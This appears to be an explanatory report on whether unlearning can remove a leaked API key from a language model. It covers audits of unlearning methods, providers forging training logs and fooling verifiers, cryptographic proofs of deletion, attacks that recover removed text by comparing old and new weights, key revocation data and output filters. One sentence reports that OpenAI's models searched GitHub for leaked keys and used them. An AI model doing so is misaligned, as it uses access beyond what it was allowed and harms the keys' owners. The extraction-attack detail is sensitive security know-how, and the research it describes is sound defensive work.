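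Membership inference can also give a lower bound on a guarantee's ε. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) states that under differential privacy with δ = 0, the rate of correct detections divided by the rate of false alarms can be at most e^ε. The same rule holds for certified unlearning, where a false alarm means flagging a retrained reference model. If a test flags 10% of unlearned models but only 0.1% of retrained ones, the ratio is 100, so ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6.

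### Measuring ε for an unlearning method

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit on this principle. The auditor needs to be able to run the company's training and unlearning programs many times, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside part of the training data as candidates for removal and divide it into batches.
2. Choose half of the batches at random and train a model on them together with the retained data. The other half stay out.
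3. Run the unlearning method to remove the chosen batches.
4. Examine only the unlearned model and guess which batches it trained on and which it never saw, skipping the doubtful ones.
5. Repeat with new random choices and average the number of correct guesses.

The auditor guesses whether the model learned and then unlearned an example or never saw it. After perfect unlearning, the auditor would be right about half the time. To make good guesses, the auditor first does calibration runs in which the answer is known. As in LiRA, the auditor fits one bell curve to the scores of unlearned examples and another to the scores of examples the model never saw.

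Correct guesses translate into a lower bound on ε. With δ = 0, a certified method keeps every unlearned model within a factor of e^ε of the same retrained reference, so the probabilities of any result under two different choices of batches differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If there are M equally likely choices, the auditor can name the right one with probability at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1).

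With two batches, one in and one out, M is 2. An auditor who guesses correctly in 90% of a very large number of runs has shown that e^(2ε) is at least 9, so ε is at least 1.1. With more batches, the calculation sums the probabilities of all the choices that fit a given number of correct guesses. The auditor then reports a value of ε that the observed score rules out with 95% confidence.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the audit to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and to a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For CIFAR-100, they chose the removal candidates either at random or mostly from different categories than the retained images. The table shows the lower bounds on ε for three methods that lack a valid proof.

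| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, different categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

The proof for the Newton-style update assumes convex losses, so it doesn't apply to these networks, and the update produced the largest bound in the audit. This is the audit's most useful result, because a company could easily advertise a certificate based on such a proof without noticing that its model breaks the assumptions.

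On CIFAR-100 images, the two certified methods, model clipping and rewind-to-delete, gave very small bounds, while the heuristic methods' bounds often exceeded 50 to 60. The researchers did not show this clear separation on text, because they tested no certified method on Shakespeare. The bounds there ranged from 0.17 to about 16.

A small lower bound on ε from an audit is weak evidence of good unlearning. The bound was 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare, though that method has no proof behind it, and 0 on CIFAR-100 for one version of a method that alternates ascent with ordinary training. For model clipping, it was about 0 even at a certified ε of 100,000. On a convex problem with a single weight, where the audit should work best, the highest lower bound was about 2.5 for a certified ε of 10.

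The audit of model clipping also could not have produced a large bound. It used six batches of 750 images, because large batches should be easier to detect, but there are only 20 ways to choose half of six batches. By the formula above, perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The audits of the heuristic methods used 4,500 single-image batches, which allow far larger bounds.

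These bounds are hard for a key's owner to interpret. If a method had an ε of 79.5 and δ = 0, an attacker's chance of guessing a 128-bit key would be at most about 1 in 10,000, which is poor protection. With an ε of 16.06, the limit would be about 3 × 10⁻³². But each CIFAR-100 run removed about 2,250 images at once, and removing one key could leave much less evidence. The audit also assumes δ = 0, while nearly all of the risk to a random key can come from δ. If a method leaves the key intact once in ten billion runs, an auditor would need billions of runs to have a reasonable chance of seeing it.

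Because this test requires repeated training, it audits a method rather than a single model. Each heuristic method needed 50 calibration runs and 10 test runs, and model clipping needed 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 choices. So many runs are feasible for a small classifier, but training a frontier model 60 times to check one deletion is impractical. Planting many canaries in one run would save computation, but *Detectability without Interference* explains that the canaries can interfere with each other and weaken the test. Sarmasarkar and colleagues borrowed the idea of testing many items together but still needed repeated runs for tight bounds.

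An auditor also cannot apply the procedure to a model after its release, because the random choice has to come before training. A good result on small models shows that the removal method can work, but the company may still have used different settings on the large model, missed a copy of the key or never run the method at all.

### When the provider wants to pass

The discussion so far has assumed that the provider is honest. A dishonest provider might skip unlearning to avoid its cost or the resulting loss of model quality, and still tell the owner that the key is gone.

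In one proposed safeguard, data owners plant markers before training, which are examples that give the model a distinctive reaction. After asking the provider to remove these examples, the owners check whether the reaction has disappeared. Another safeguard requires the provider to record each step of retraining so that a verifier can replay it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a provider can satisfy both checks and still preserve information from the data it claims to have removed. Markers are also of little use for a leaked key, because its owner rarely expected the leak and so is unlikely to have planted any.

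The provider controls the model's outputs, which is a more basic problem for checks that rely on them. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested three output-based verifiers on image classifiers that gave the expected answers although their internal processing of the images had not changed. The verifiers accepted on average 97.0% of these classifiers when the request was to remove a whole category, and 97.7% when it was to remove individual images.

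The same paper proposes an alternative verifier that compares the internal signals of the old and new models on the removed images and on an equal number of similar retained images. It measures four kinds of change: which units respond most strongly, how far an image's internal representation moves, which other images are closest to it, and how well it still fits among images of its own category. Unlearning should produce larger changes for the removed images than for the retained ones. The verifier shuffles the labels "removed" and "retained" many times to measure how large a difference arises by chance, and accepts the claim of unlearning only if at least two of the four measures support it.

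This verifier rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It correctly classified honest unlearning 98.9% of the time for categories and 94.9% for individual images. However, the deceptive models kept their original internal representations, so the result doesn't show how well the verifier would detect a provider who tried to imitate the internal changes. Zhou and colleagues argue that such imitation would be much harder and more resource-intensive.

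The verifier checks whether the provider carried out an unlearning operation, but the owner of a key needs to know whether the key is gone. It classified several heuristic methods as honest unlearning, although other audits have found that such methods leave traces. When the provider had removed only three quarters of the requested data, the verifier still accepted 84.2% of category requests and 64.7% of requests for individual images. The test would also be weak for a single key. With one removed item and one retained item, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so even the strongest possible result would have a one-in-two probability of occurring by chance.

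The method needs both models, the removed data, matching retained data and a system trusted to report the internal signals accurately. Zhou and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. For language models, probes like those Goel and colleagues used also use internal signals, but they have the limits already described for random strings.

### What an auditor needs, and the risk to a live key

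The kind of access determines which results are possible.

| The auditor has | A test can show | A test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | That the key appears in an answer | A key that is filtered or rarely appears |
| Token probabilities | That the key outranks random strings | A memory that only another prompt brings out |
| Weights | The same, plus the results of probes, rounding and relearning | Anything that needs a method nobody has tried |
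| The training and unlearning programs | A lower bound on the method's ε | A mistake made on the deployed model |

Testing a model's probabilities detects memorization much better than testing the text it generates. In one Hubble model, Wei and colleagues found a significant effect on the probabilities of Wikipedia passages planted 4 times, but a test of verbatim copying showed differences only for passages planted at least 16 times. The provider still controls any probabilities returned through its own service. An auditor with the weights can calculate them independently, but has to know that the provider is serving those same weights to customers.

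*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends testing the unlearned model's outputs and also comparing its internal representations with those of a retrained model, but for a large language model, a retrained version usually doesn't exist. An auditor also needs the original model to check that the key was detectable before unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing versions can expose what the provider removed, so an audit's rules should specify which versions the auditor may see. The paper also recommends testing again after later updates.

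An auditor must have the key to rank it against other strings. If the key still works, the audit creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse, and queries to a hosted model may leave the key in the provider's logs. The owner could hide the key in a list of a million random strings and ask for scores on all of them. This gives little protection, since a dishonest recipient could try each string on the service that the key unlocks, and a provider could search its training data for them.

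With an open-weight model, the key's owner can run the test on a private computer without sharing the key. With a hosted model, it is safest to revoke the key before sharing it. A revoked key works equally well for the audit, because revoking it doesn't change what the model has memorized.

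## Can a provider prove that it deleted a key?

A provider could prove how it produced the model instead of letting others test the finished model. If the owner of a key could be sure that the provider had trained the weights from scratch on data without the key, nobody would need to test them. But the provider runs the training on its own computers and keeps the records itself.

### Training logs

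The simplest evidence is a training log, which researchers call a proof of learning. As it trains the model, the provider regularly saves checkpoints of the weights and records the batches of data and the settings it used between them. A verifier can load a checkpoint, repeat the training with the logged batches and settings, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because processors add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the verifier accepts any difference below a small threshold. To claim that it retrained without a key, the provider submits a log in which no batch contains the key.

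Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a provider could fake this log without retraining. Suppose one file in a batch of 1,000 contains the key. The training step depends only on the average of the 1,000 gradients. If the provider can find another batch that lacks the key but has nearly the same average, it can put that batch in the log and leave every checkpoint unchanged. This substitution, called forging, makes it look as if the original weights came from data without the key.

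Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients vary less. If single-example gradients have total variance σ², the average over b examples is at least a distance r from the overall mean with probability at most σ²/(br²). Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each step that used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that best reproduced the logged update. With batches of 1,000, the reproduced weights differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶.

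If the data contains two identical files, the provider can forge without a search by naming the second file wherever it used the first. A company that ignored a deletion request can therefore have the same weights as one that deleted the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, and that someone outside the company must be able to check that procedure.

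Forging a log is less useful for hiding a strongly memorized random key. It doesn't change the weights, so a test that ranks the key among random strings would still expose the key.

### How practical is forging?

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which only one set of training examples could have produced a given training step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments, including some that the earlier method had counted as forgeable. The papers disagree because the earlier work allowed a small error at each step, while this one allows none and shows that small errors grow into clearly different final models.

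A verifier with the original hardware, software and random seeds can use a threshold of zero. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, used four networks with up to 5.7 million weights to measure the errors that honest verifiers would see without that setup. When they forged whole batches with the published attacks, the errors in two common number formats were at least 10,000 times the largest of those errors, so an informed verifier would easily notice. In BF16, which many language models use, the forged errors were only about 100 times larger.

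Hiding one file is easier than hiding a whole batch, because the provider can keep the other examples. When Suliman and colleagues replaced a single example in a BF16 batch of 100, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than an honest provider's, so their results are less reassuring for a key in one file than for a whole batch. They also found that examples the model predicted badly were harder to forge, because they have large gradients. A random key is hard to predict until the model has memorized it, so the provider may struggle to forge the first few steps that used it.

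*The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen data point has an extremely small chance of working as a forgery. The result doesn't cover forgeries that a provider designs deliberately. Suliman and colleagues proved that exact forgeries can exist for batches of more than one example, but their forgeries used invalid inputs, such as images with pixel values outside the allowed range. They suspect that finding forgeries with valid inputs is computationally infeasible.

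Choosing the threshold is difficult even without forgers. In one of their examples, a verifier sets it at 10⁻⁸, the error it sees on its own graphics card. It would then reject an honest log from another type of card, where the error could reach 10⁻⁶. A looser threshold makes forgery easier. The verifier also has to see the training data and repeat every step, which Suliman and colleagues say may be impossible for large language models.

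### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a computation without repeating it or seeing the data. They start with a commitment, a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. A provider can commit to a file by publishing its hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so the provider can't swap the file later.

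A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement might be: "I know a dataset with this hash, and training on it gives a model with that hash." To prove it, the provider translates the whole training run into simple equations. A step that lowers a weight by a tenth of its gradient, for example, becomes

new weight = old weight − 0.1 × gradient.

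The provider's private data and every intermediate result must satisfy all the equations. Many proof systems combine the equations into one polynomial that equals zero everywhere if they all hold. If any equation fails, the polynomial is zero at very few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose the error. A hash of the provider's earlier commitments determines the point, so the provider can't choose one that hides the error.

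*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) defines what a proof covering a whole training run should guarantee. According to the paper, general-purpose proof systems can in theory handle any model but take far too long to be practical.

### Following one key through a deletion

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) combined these tools into a complete scheme. Suppose a developer has supplied a configuration file containing an API key.

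1. The provider hashes the file together with the developer's user ID. It links the hashes of all the records in a chain, where each new value is a hash of the previous value and the next record's hash. The last value commits to the whole dataset. A second chain, empty at first, lists deleted records.
2. The provider trains the model. It publishes hashes of the model and both lists, with a proof that the agreed training program produced this model from the committed data.
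3. The developer asks for the file to be deleted. The provider moves its hash to the deleted list, runs the agreed unlearning program, and publishes new hashes with a proof that it did both.
4. The provider sends the developer the chain value just before the file's place in the deleted list, and the hashes of all later entries. The developer hashes the file, recomputes the rest of the chain and compares the result with the published value. A match shows that the file is on the deleted list. The proof from step 3 shows that no record is on both lists, so the file is not in the training set. This is called a proof of non-membership.
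5. With every later update, the provider proves that it has not removed anything from the deleted list or added a listed record to the training data.

A provider would have to break the hash function or the proof system to put the same record back and still pass these checks. The developer has to keep checking later updates, or trust an auditor to do it.

The hashes in step 4 don't reveal other people's random keys, but they might reveal weak passwords. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that hashes hide the data only if there are enough possible inputs. Someone who knew the user ID and everything in a deleted file except a 20-bit password could find the password by hashing up to about a million versions of the file until one matched.

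### The same key in another record

The scheme hashes each record as a whole, so adding one blank line to the configuration file changes the hash. If an edited copy stays in the training data, the proof that the original is absent remains valid, but the model can still learn the key from the copy. The same happens if another user supplies an identical file, because the user ID is part of the hash. A dishonest provider could also invent a user to put the file back. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem out of scope. They suggest that a public log of added data could expose such repeats, but point out that an honest user might have the same data.

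This is a serious gap for leaked keys, since Truffle Security found that each working credential was exposed about twice, on average, in public code. The scheme also assumes that users supply their own data, so the owner of a key scraped from the web would need to get the exact record the provider stored before checking anything.

A better proof for this purpose would show that none of the committed records contains the key. The same cryptographic tools could prove the result of a text search, which is a much simpler computation than training. The provider would have to search the whole corpus, and the search would still miss encoded or split copies.

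*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove only part of a record and prove it. The provider keeps its original commitment to the data and also commits to a grid of bits, with one bit for each part of each record, to mark what it will remove. It then proves that it retrained from scratch with the marked parts blanked out in every gradient calculation. The proof hides which parts the provider removed and how many. The researchers say the method works for any model trained by gradient descent, and one of their examples is removing the pixels that show a face. With text, the method could blank out a key and keep the rest of the file.

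Wang and colleagues also warn that proving the computation doesn't by itself prevent forging. A provider could retrain on permitted data but choose each batch to imitate the updates from the old run, so that some influence of the deleted record survives. To make it much harder for the provider to steer the training this way, they propose choosing batches with a verifiable random function, whose output looks random but comes with a proof that the provider computed it correctly.

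Random batches don't help if another record has nearly the same gradient as the deleted one, as a duplicate would. Wang and colleagues therefore also require a proof that compares the remaining records' updates with the deleted record's update and flags close matches. This comparison would probably find a copied configuration file, but it could miss a file that shares only the key, because the surrounding text also affects the gradient.

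### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues timed their proofs on a linear regression model trained on 100 examples of ten numbers each. Generating the proof for the original training took about four and a half minutes on a server with 256 GB of memory. They then deleted ten examples in three ways. One of these, amnesiac unlearning, saves the weight changes from each example during training and later subtracts those from the deleted examples.

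| Unlearning method | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |

The largest network that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested had four hidden neurons, and proving its training on 100 examples took 24 minutes. The network had roughly 50 weights and was trained for three passes through the data, so the proof covered about 15,000 changes to individual weights. At that rate, proving the training of VaultGemma, which has a billion weights and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, would take about 40 trillion years. This estimate is crude, and the researchers did not try to optimize the proof system, but a system a billion times faster would still need 40,000 years on a single server.

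Bell and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed to prove that a convex model was trained with differential privacy. Proving that a provider followed DP-SGD normally means checking the clipping and noise at every step, which is nearly all of the training computation. For a convex model, checking the solution takes less computation than finding it, because the gradient is zero at the lowest point of the loss. The verifier only has to confirm that the gradient at the provider's solution is close enough to zero.

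Their training method works in rounds, each with half as many records as the one before, and adds noise after each round. The verifier checks one gradient per record and log₂ n noise values per weight, where n is the number of records and the logarithm is rounded up. With 60,000 records, that is 16 noise values per weight. For a logistic regression model on data the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The design lets anyone check the proof, but they timed a version without that feature.

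Bell and colleagues say that the same techniques can verify approximate unlearning. But the saving depends on a convex loss, so it doesn't extend to a language model that has memorized a key.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from changing a running program or reading its data. A provider could run training and unlearning inside one. The user would then receive a signed summary of what ran, as Eisenhofer and colleagues describe. This should take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor runs the training program directly without proving each calculation.

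In return, the key's owner has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the security of its chips. Attackers can sometimes infer protected data from side effects such as timing or memory use. In 2022, Eisenhofer and colleagues also listed as drawbacks limited memory and difficulties with GPUs, which do most of the computation in training a language model. They described a separate scheme that combines trusted hardware with SISA, the sharded training method.

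Trusted hardware doesn't solve the problem of missed copies, because it will run a program correctly even if the data still contains the key. Wang and colleagues add that the existing hardware scheme doesn't prevent forging either.

### Proving the right procedure

In Eisenhofer and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent was the fastest method to prove, taking about a fifth as long as retraining. But the proof shows only that the provider ran the agreed number of steps. The scheme removes the file from its list of training data under any unlearning method, so the developer could receive a valid proof that the file is absent from that list while the weights still contain the key.

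A proof of retraining is much more useful. If the provider proves that it started from weights chosen without the key, used only data without the key and could not steer the choice of batches, the key could not have influenced the model. The owner doesn't need a proof of the original training, because retraining doesn't use the old weights. So a provider could do this for a model it trained years ago, even if it kept no log of that training.

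A provider could also prove that it ran a certified unlearning method, which would give outsiders that method's guarantee. For model clipping, the noisy fine-tuning method from Koloskova and colleagues, the provider would again not need to prove how it trained the original model, because the guarantee holds for any starting weights. It would have to prove that it applied the clipping and noise correctly and that the retained data did not contain the key. The provider must not be able to choose the noise, since it could choose zero, and outsiders must not learn it, since they could subtract it. Bell and colleagues handle this with commitments to random values. If δ is tiny, the owner of a random 128-bit key would then have the same strong limit on recovery as before, without having to trust the provider's account.

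The proof must also cover the stored weights, because proving that an update ran doesn't show how much rounding error it left, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their work on ExecCert. A provider could also prove that it deleted the key from one model, then serve another. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which a provider could address by proving that each answer came from the model with the published hash.

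## What if copies of the old model remain, and is revoking the key enough?

Unlearning changes only the copy of the weights it is applied to. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, later learns that it has memorized an API key, and publishes a corrected version. Everyone who downloaded the first version still has the key on disk, even if the company can prove that the second version doesn't contain it. The company can't recall the files and usually doesn't know who has them.

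### Where the old weights survive

Other developers fine-tune released weights and publish the results as new models, which can keep much of what the original memorized. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured this with Meditron-7B, a medical model built on Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on medical questions and checked whether it still reproduced 50-token passages from its earlier training data. Judging by their figures for clinical guidelines, it still reproduced between 71 and 93% of the passages it had reproduced before, depending on prompt length. Many of these passages were boilerplate, though. Of 400 guideline passages that the researchers read, 192 were identical disclaimers, and text repeated that often probably survives fine-tuning better than a key that appears only once or twice in the training data.

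*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites research in which targeted fine-tuning made models more likely to output text from their original training. A descendant of the old model that doesn't output the key today might therefore do so after someone else fine-tunes it.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that models distilled from another model memorized far less of the training data than models fine-tuned in the usual way, but still inherited some of the examples that the original model had memorized. Removing the riskiest examples before distillation reduced memorization further.

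The company itself has reasons to keep the old weights. *TRACE* (2026) lists rollback, debugging, auditing and staged deployment, all of which can give engineers or auditors access to both the old and new weights. A checkpoint saved before the model first trained on the key is harmless, but the company has to find every later checkpoint, including backups, and delete it or restrict access to it.

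### Comparing the old model with the new one

Someone who has the old model can try to extract the key from it. Having the new model as well can make this easier, because the removed text accounts for some of the differences between the two. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that comparing two versions of a model can reveal that a particular record was deleted, even when the original model alone revealed little about it.

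In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that comparing the model from before and after unlearning can also reveal the deleted text, even when the unlearning is exact. They fine-tuned language models on a collection of texts, then fine-tuned the same base model again without a random tenth of the collection. The attacker knew the beginning of each removed text, usually the first half, and had to reproduce the rest exactly. For the questions and answers about invented authors, the attacker knew the question and had to produce the answer. The table shows the share of removed texts recovered.

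| Removed texts | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Synthetic patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The new model alone revealed almost nothing, as expected with exact unlearning. Comparing it with the old model helped most when the old model had memorized the texts only moderately, and helped less as the researchers trained the old model for longer. So if a key was memorized too faintly for anyone to extract it from the old model alone, publishing a corrected version might make extraction possible.

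In these experiments, the two models shared a base and differed only in a short fine-tuning run. Two models trained separately on trillions of tokens would differ in many other ways, which might hide the effect of one deletion. Wu and colleagues tested this on a small scale by adding unrelated text to the second run. The attack's success fell only slightly, even when they added ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed.

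*TRACE* describes an attack that uses a model's weights from before and after removal and needs no part of the removed text. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1.1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then used gradient ascent, NPO and four related methods to remove eight short texts at a time. The attack reconstructed 61% to 96% of the removed texts in full, depending on the model, dataset and method. A similar search that ranked candidates using only the old model recovered 0% to 48%. When the researchers removed 128 texts at once from Llama 2 7B, the attack still recovered more than 70%.

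Releasing only a compressed version of the new model gave no protection. In one test, the attack recovered 95% of the texts whether the new model had its full weights or 4-bit ones. An attacker without the weights could still recover some of the texts by using token probabilities from both the old and new models. In a test on TinyLlama, this method recovered 55% of the texts, compared with 76% for an attacker who had the weights.

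These rates are probably higher than a company would see for a single leaked key. The models had trained on each text five times in the main tests, and both studies used ordinary sentences or questions and answers rather than random strings. Even so, the results are strong evidence that a company shouldn't publish both versions and assume the removed material is safe.

### Why a guarantee for the new model doesn't cover the pair

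A simple average shows how two harmless numbers can reveal a secret together. Suppose an employer publishes the average salary of 100 employees, $50,300. One employee objects, so the employer publishes a new average for the other 99, which is $50,000. The new figure contains nothing about the employee who left the list. Anyone with both figures can calculate that employee's salary:

100 × 50,300 − 99 × 50,000 = $80,000.

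The new average meets the definition of exact unlearning, because the employer would have published the same figure if that employee had never been on the list. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that simple machine learning models can leak a deleted record in much the same way, even when the company trains the second model from scratch without that record.

Certified unlearning compares the new model U with a retrained reference R. It puts no limit on what the old model M reveals. An attacker who has both can always ignore the new one, so for the best attack in each case,

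Pr[success with M and U] ≥ Pr[success with M alone].

If the old model outputs the key when prompted for it, the right-hand side is close to 1, no matter how small ε and δ are for the new model.

Differential privacy in the original training can limit what an attacker learns about a key from the old and retrained models together. Its bound holds even against an attacker who knows every other training record. That attacker could do the retraining without the company's help, so having the retrained model doesn't weaken the bound for a key in one record. The company must use fresh randomness when it retrains, because if it reused the original noise, an attacker could compare the models and cancel out some of the noise that hides the key.

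The same reasoning helps explain why heuristic unlearning leaks more than retraining. Gradient ascent calculates its changes from the removed text, so the difference between the old and new models carries information about that text. In one *TRACE* experiment, the attack recovered 51.25% of the texts after NPO but 5% after retraining, which never uses them.

Adding noise during unlearning is a partial defense. Wu and colleagues found that enough noise removed most of the advantage an attacker gains from having both models, but left the new model barely better than the base model at the task it was trained for. They argue that future guarantees should hold against attackers who have earlier checkpoints.

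*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that attackers can rarely obtain both the old and new models, because providers usually replace one with the other. This assumption is reasonable when the weights stay on a provider's servers, but it fails for open-weight models, because users can keep the old weights they downloaded. Wu and colleagues also point out that users of a hosted model may have saved its token probabilities before the deletion.

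### What revocation does

The owner of a key can avoid all these problems by revoking it. The service that issued the key marks it as invalid and refuses every later attempt to use it. The string remains in the old weights, the models fine-tuned from them and the web archives, but an attacker who recovers all 128 bits can't use the key.

Revocation is also much easier to verify than unlearning. The key's owner can try the key and see whether the service rejects it, without access to any model or training data. They don't need to find every copy of the model, and the result doesn't depend on ε, δ or the honesty of an AI company. Revocation should come first whenever possible.

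Revoking the key can't undo anything an attacker has already done with it, so the owner should also check the account's records. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose exposed GitHub token gave full access to firmware that many makers of drones and toys use. The developer revoked the token, then reviewed the code's change history and found no sign of tampering.

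### Why so many leaked keys still work

Truffle Security tested keys from The Stack v3 in July 2026 and found that 543,699 still worked. Half of these had been public for at least 784 days, a tenth for more than 6.3 years, and the oldest since 2009. The firm dated each leak by the last change to the file, so the keys may have been public for longer.

GitHub alerts the owners of public repositories when it finds a secret. Since February 2024, it has also by default blocked uploads that contain a recognized secret, although developers can override the block. It forwards leaked tokens to the companies that issued them and advises those companies to treat every reported token as compromised, but its program doesn't require them to revoke any. A leaked key can therefore keep working even after the only company able to disable it has been notified.

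Truffle Security reports that blocking uploads roughly halved the rate at which recognized types of key reached public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials were types that GitHub doesn't block by default, including 51,067 login strings for MongoDB databases and 33,343 Google API keys. Some Google keys, such as those used to display maps, are meant to appear in web pages, while others let the holder run up charges on an AI model. Both kinds start with the same characters, so a pattern rule can't distinguish them.

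For the same reason, the total probably includes some keys that are safe to publish. Demir and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier Truffle Security scan. The scan of The Stack v3 also counted only keys that still worked, so it doesn't show what share of leaked keys their owners eventually revoke.

Following a fixed group of keys gives a better estimate of that share. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the working secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian, like Truffle Security, sells tools for finding secrets. Owners may hesitate to revoke a key because, as the article's title suggests, they don't know which of their systems depend on it.

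Human attackers and automated systems both search for working keys. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, September 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had looked for leaked keys and used them.

### What owners did when researchers told them

Demir and colleagues searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including cloud, payment and messaging providers. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers emailed the affected organizations to explain that they could remove the key from the page or revoke it. They then checked the pages and keys every day for two weeks, and again after about six months.

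| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows start from different totals, probably because three of the services blocked the researchers' checks. Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the exposed keys from their pages but revoked only about a quarter. By day 172, 44% of the keys no longer worked. Many keys had also reappeared on the websites by then, which the researchers attribute to accidental re-exposure.

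Deleting a key only from a web page is the same mistake as relying on its removal from a model. Copies remain in caches and archives, and the key still opens the account. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes and would have found it hard to replace. Moderately popular sites revoked keys more often than the most or least popular ones. The researchers suggest that large sites may build one key into many systems, while small ones may lack the staff or expertise to respond.

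Some owners said their keys were safe to publish because they gave only limited access. One organization had deliberately published an Amazon key that could only add data to a single stream. Several others were wrong about how much access their keys gave.

The study had no comparison group of owners who received no email, but the emails probably caused most of the removals, because without any warning only about 10% of exposed keys had disappeared from websites after a month. Revocations varied widely by service. Owners revoked 55% of the Amazon keys, but only one Telegram key and one key for the link-shortening service Bitly.

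### Where revocation fails

Revocation works because a service can refuse the key, but decrypting files with a key doesn't require a service. If an attacker has already copied an encrypted backup and later extracts the backup's key from a model, the attacker can read the backup offline. The owner can encrypt the original again with a new key, but the old key will still decrypt the attacker's copy.

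Passwords are harder to revoke than API keys because people reuse them. Changing a leaked password on one website leaves it working on every other site where the owner used it, including accounts the owner has forgotten. The old password may also help someone guess a new one that follows the same pattern.

Sometimes nobody can reach the owner. Of the 9,746 emails that Demir and colleagues sent, 58% bounced. They tried several addresses for each site and searched by hand for contacts at the most critical organizations, but reached only 71% of the sites. An AI company that finds an unknown person's key in its training data would face the same problem. It could report the key to the service that issued it, which can disable the key without finding the owner. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to public leaks by automatically disabling keys or notifying their owners.

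Personal data can't be replaced like a key, because no issuer can give a patient a new date of birth or medical history. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 patient records from a hospital system in Connecticut. The model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. In a sample of 200 outputs, the researchers found another 98 sensitive details that fell outside the standard definition of that information, such as drug use and family relationships.

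If nobody can revoke the data, removing it from the model is valuable, and surviving copies of the old model are a lasting risk. A company that expects to handle such data has good reason to limit memorization during training and keep the weights private.

### Filters that block known strings

A provider can also stop its own service from showing a string. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes a filter that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of tokens that also occurs in the training data, the filter replaces it with the most likely token that wouldn't. A Bloom filter, a compact table for testing whether an item belongs to a set, keeps the check fast. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter of this general kind at the time of the study.

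For leaked keys, a provider could use a much shorter list of only the strings that owners have reported. The provider could add a key within minutes and apply the list to every model it hosts, without retraining the models or reducing their coding ability. This would prevent most accidental disclosures.

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that filters for exact matches miss near copies. A near copy of a key may be enough for an attacker.

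A filter can also create a new leak, because users can learn about the strings it blocks from the way the service responds. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to recover private keys from the training data of a public language model, including keys that the model had not memorized. The filter in that experiment covered the whole training set, including secrets that nobody had identified, and so exposed those secrets too. A short list of revoked keys carries little risk because the keys no longer work. A list of working keys or personal details is more dangerous, so the provider has to weigh the disclosures the filter prevents against what it might reveal.

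Filtering doesn't change the weights, so a provider that relies on it has to guard them as carefully as a file that contains the key.

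## What follows for removing dangerous knowledge?

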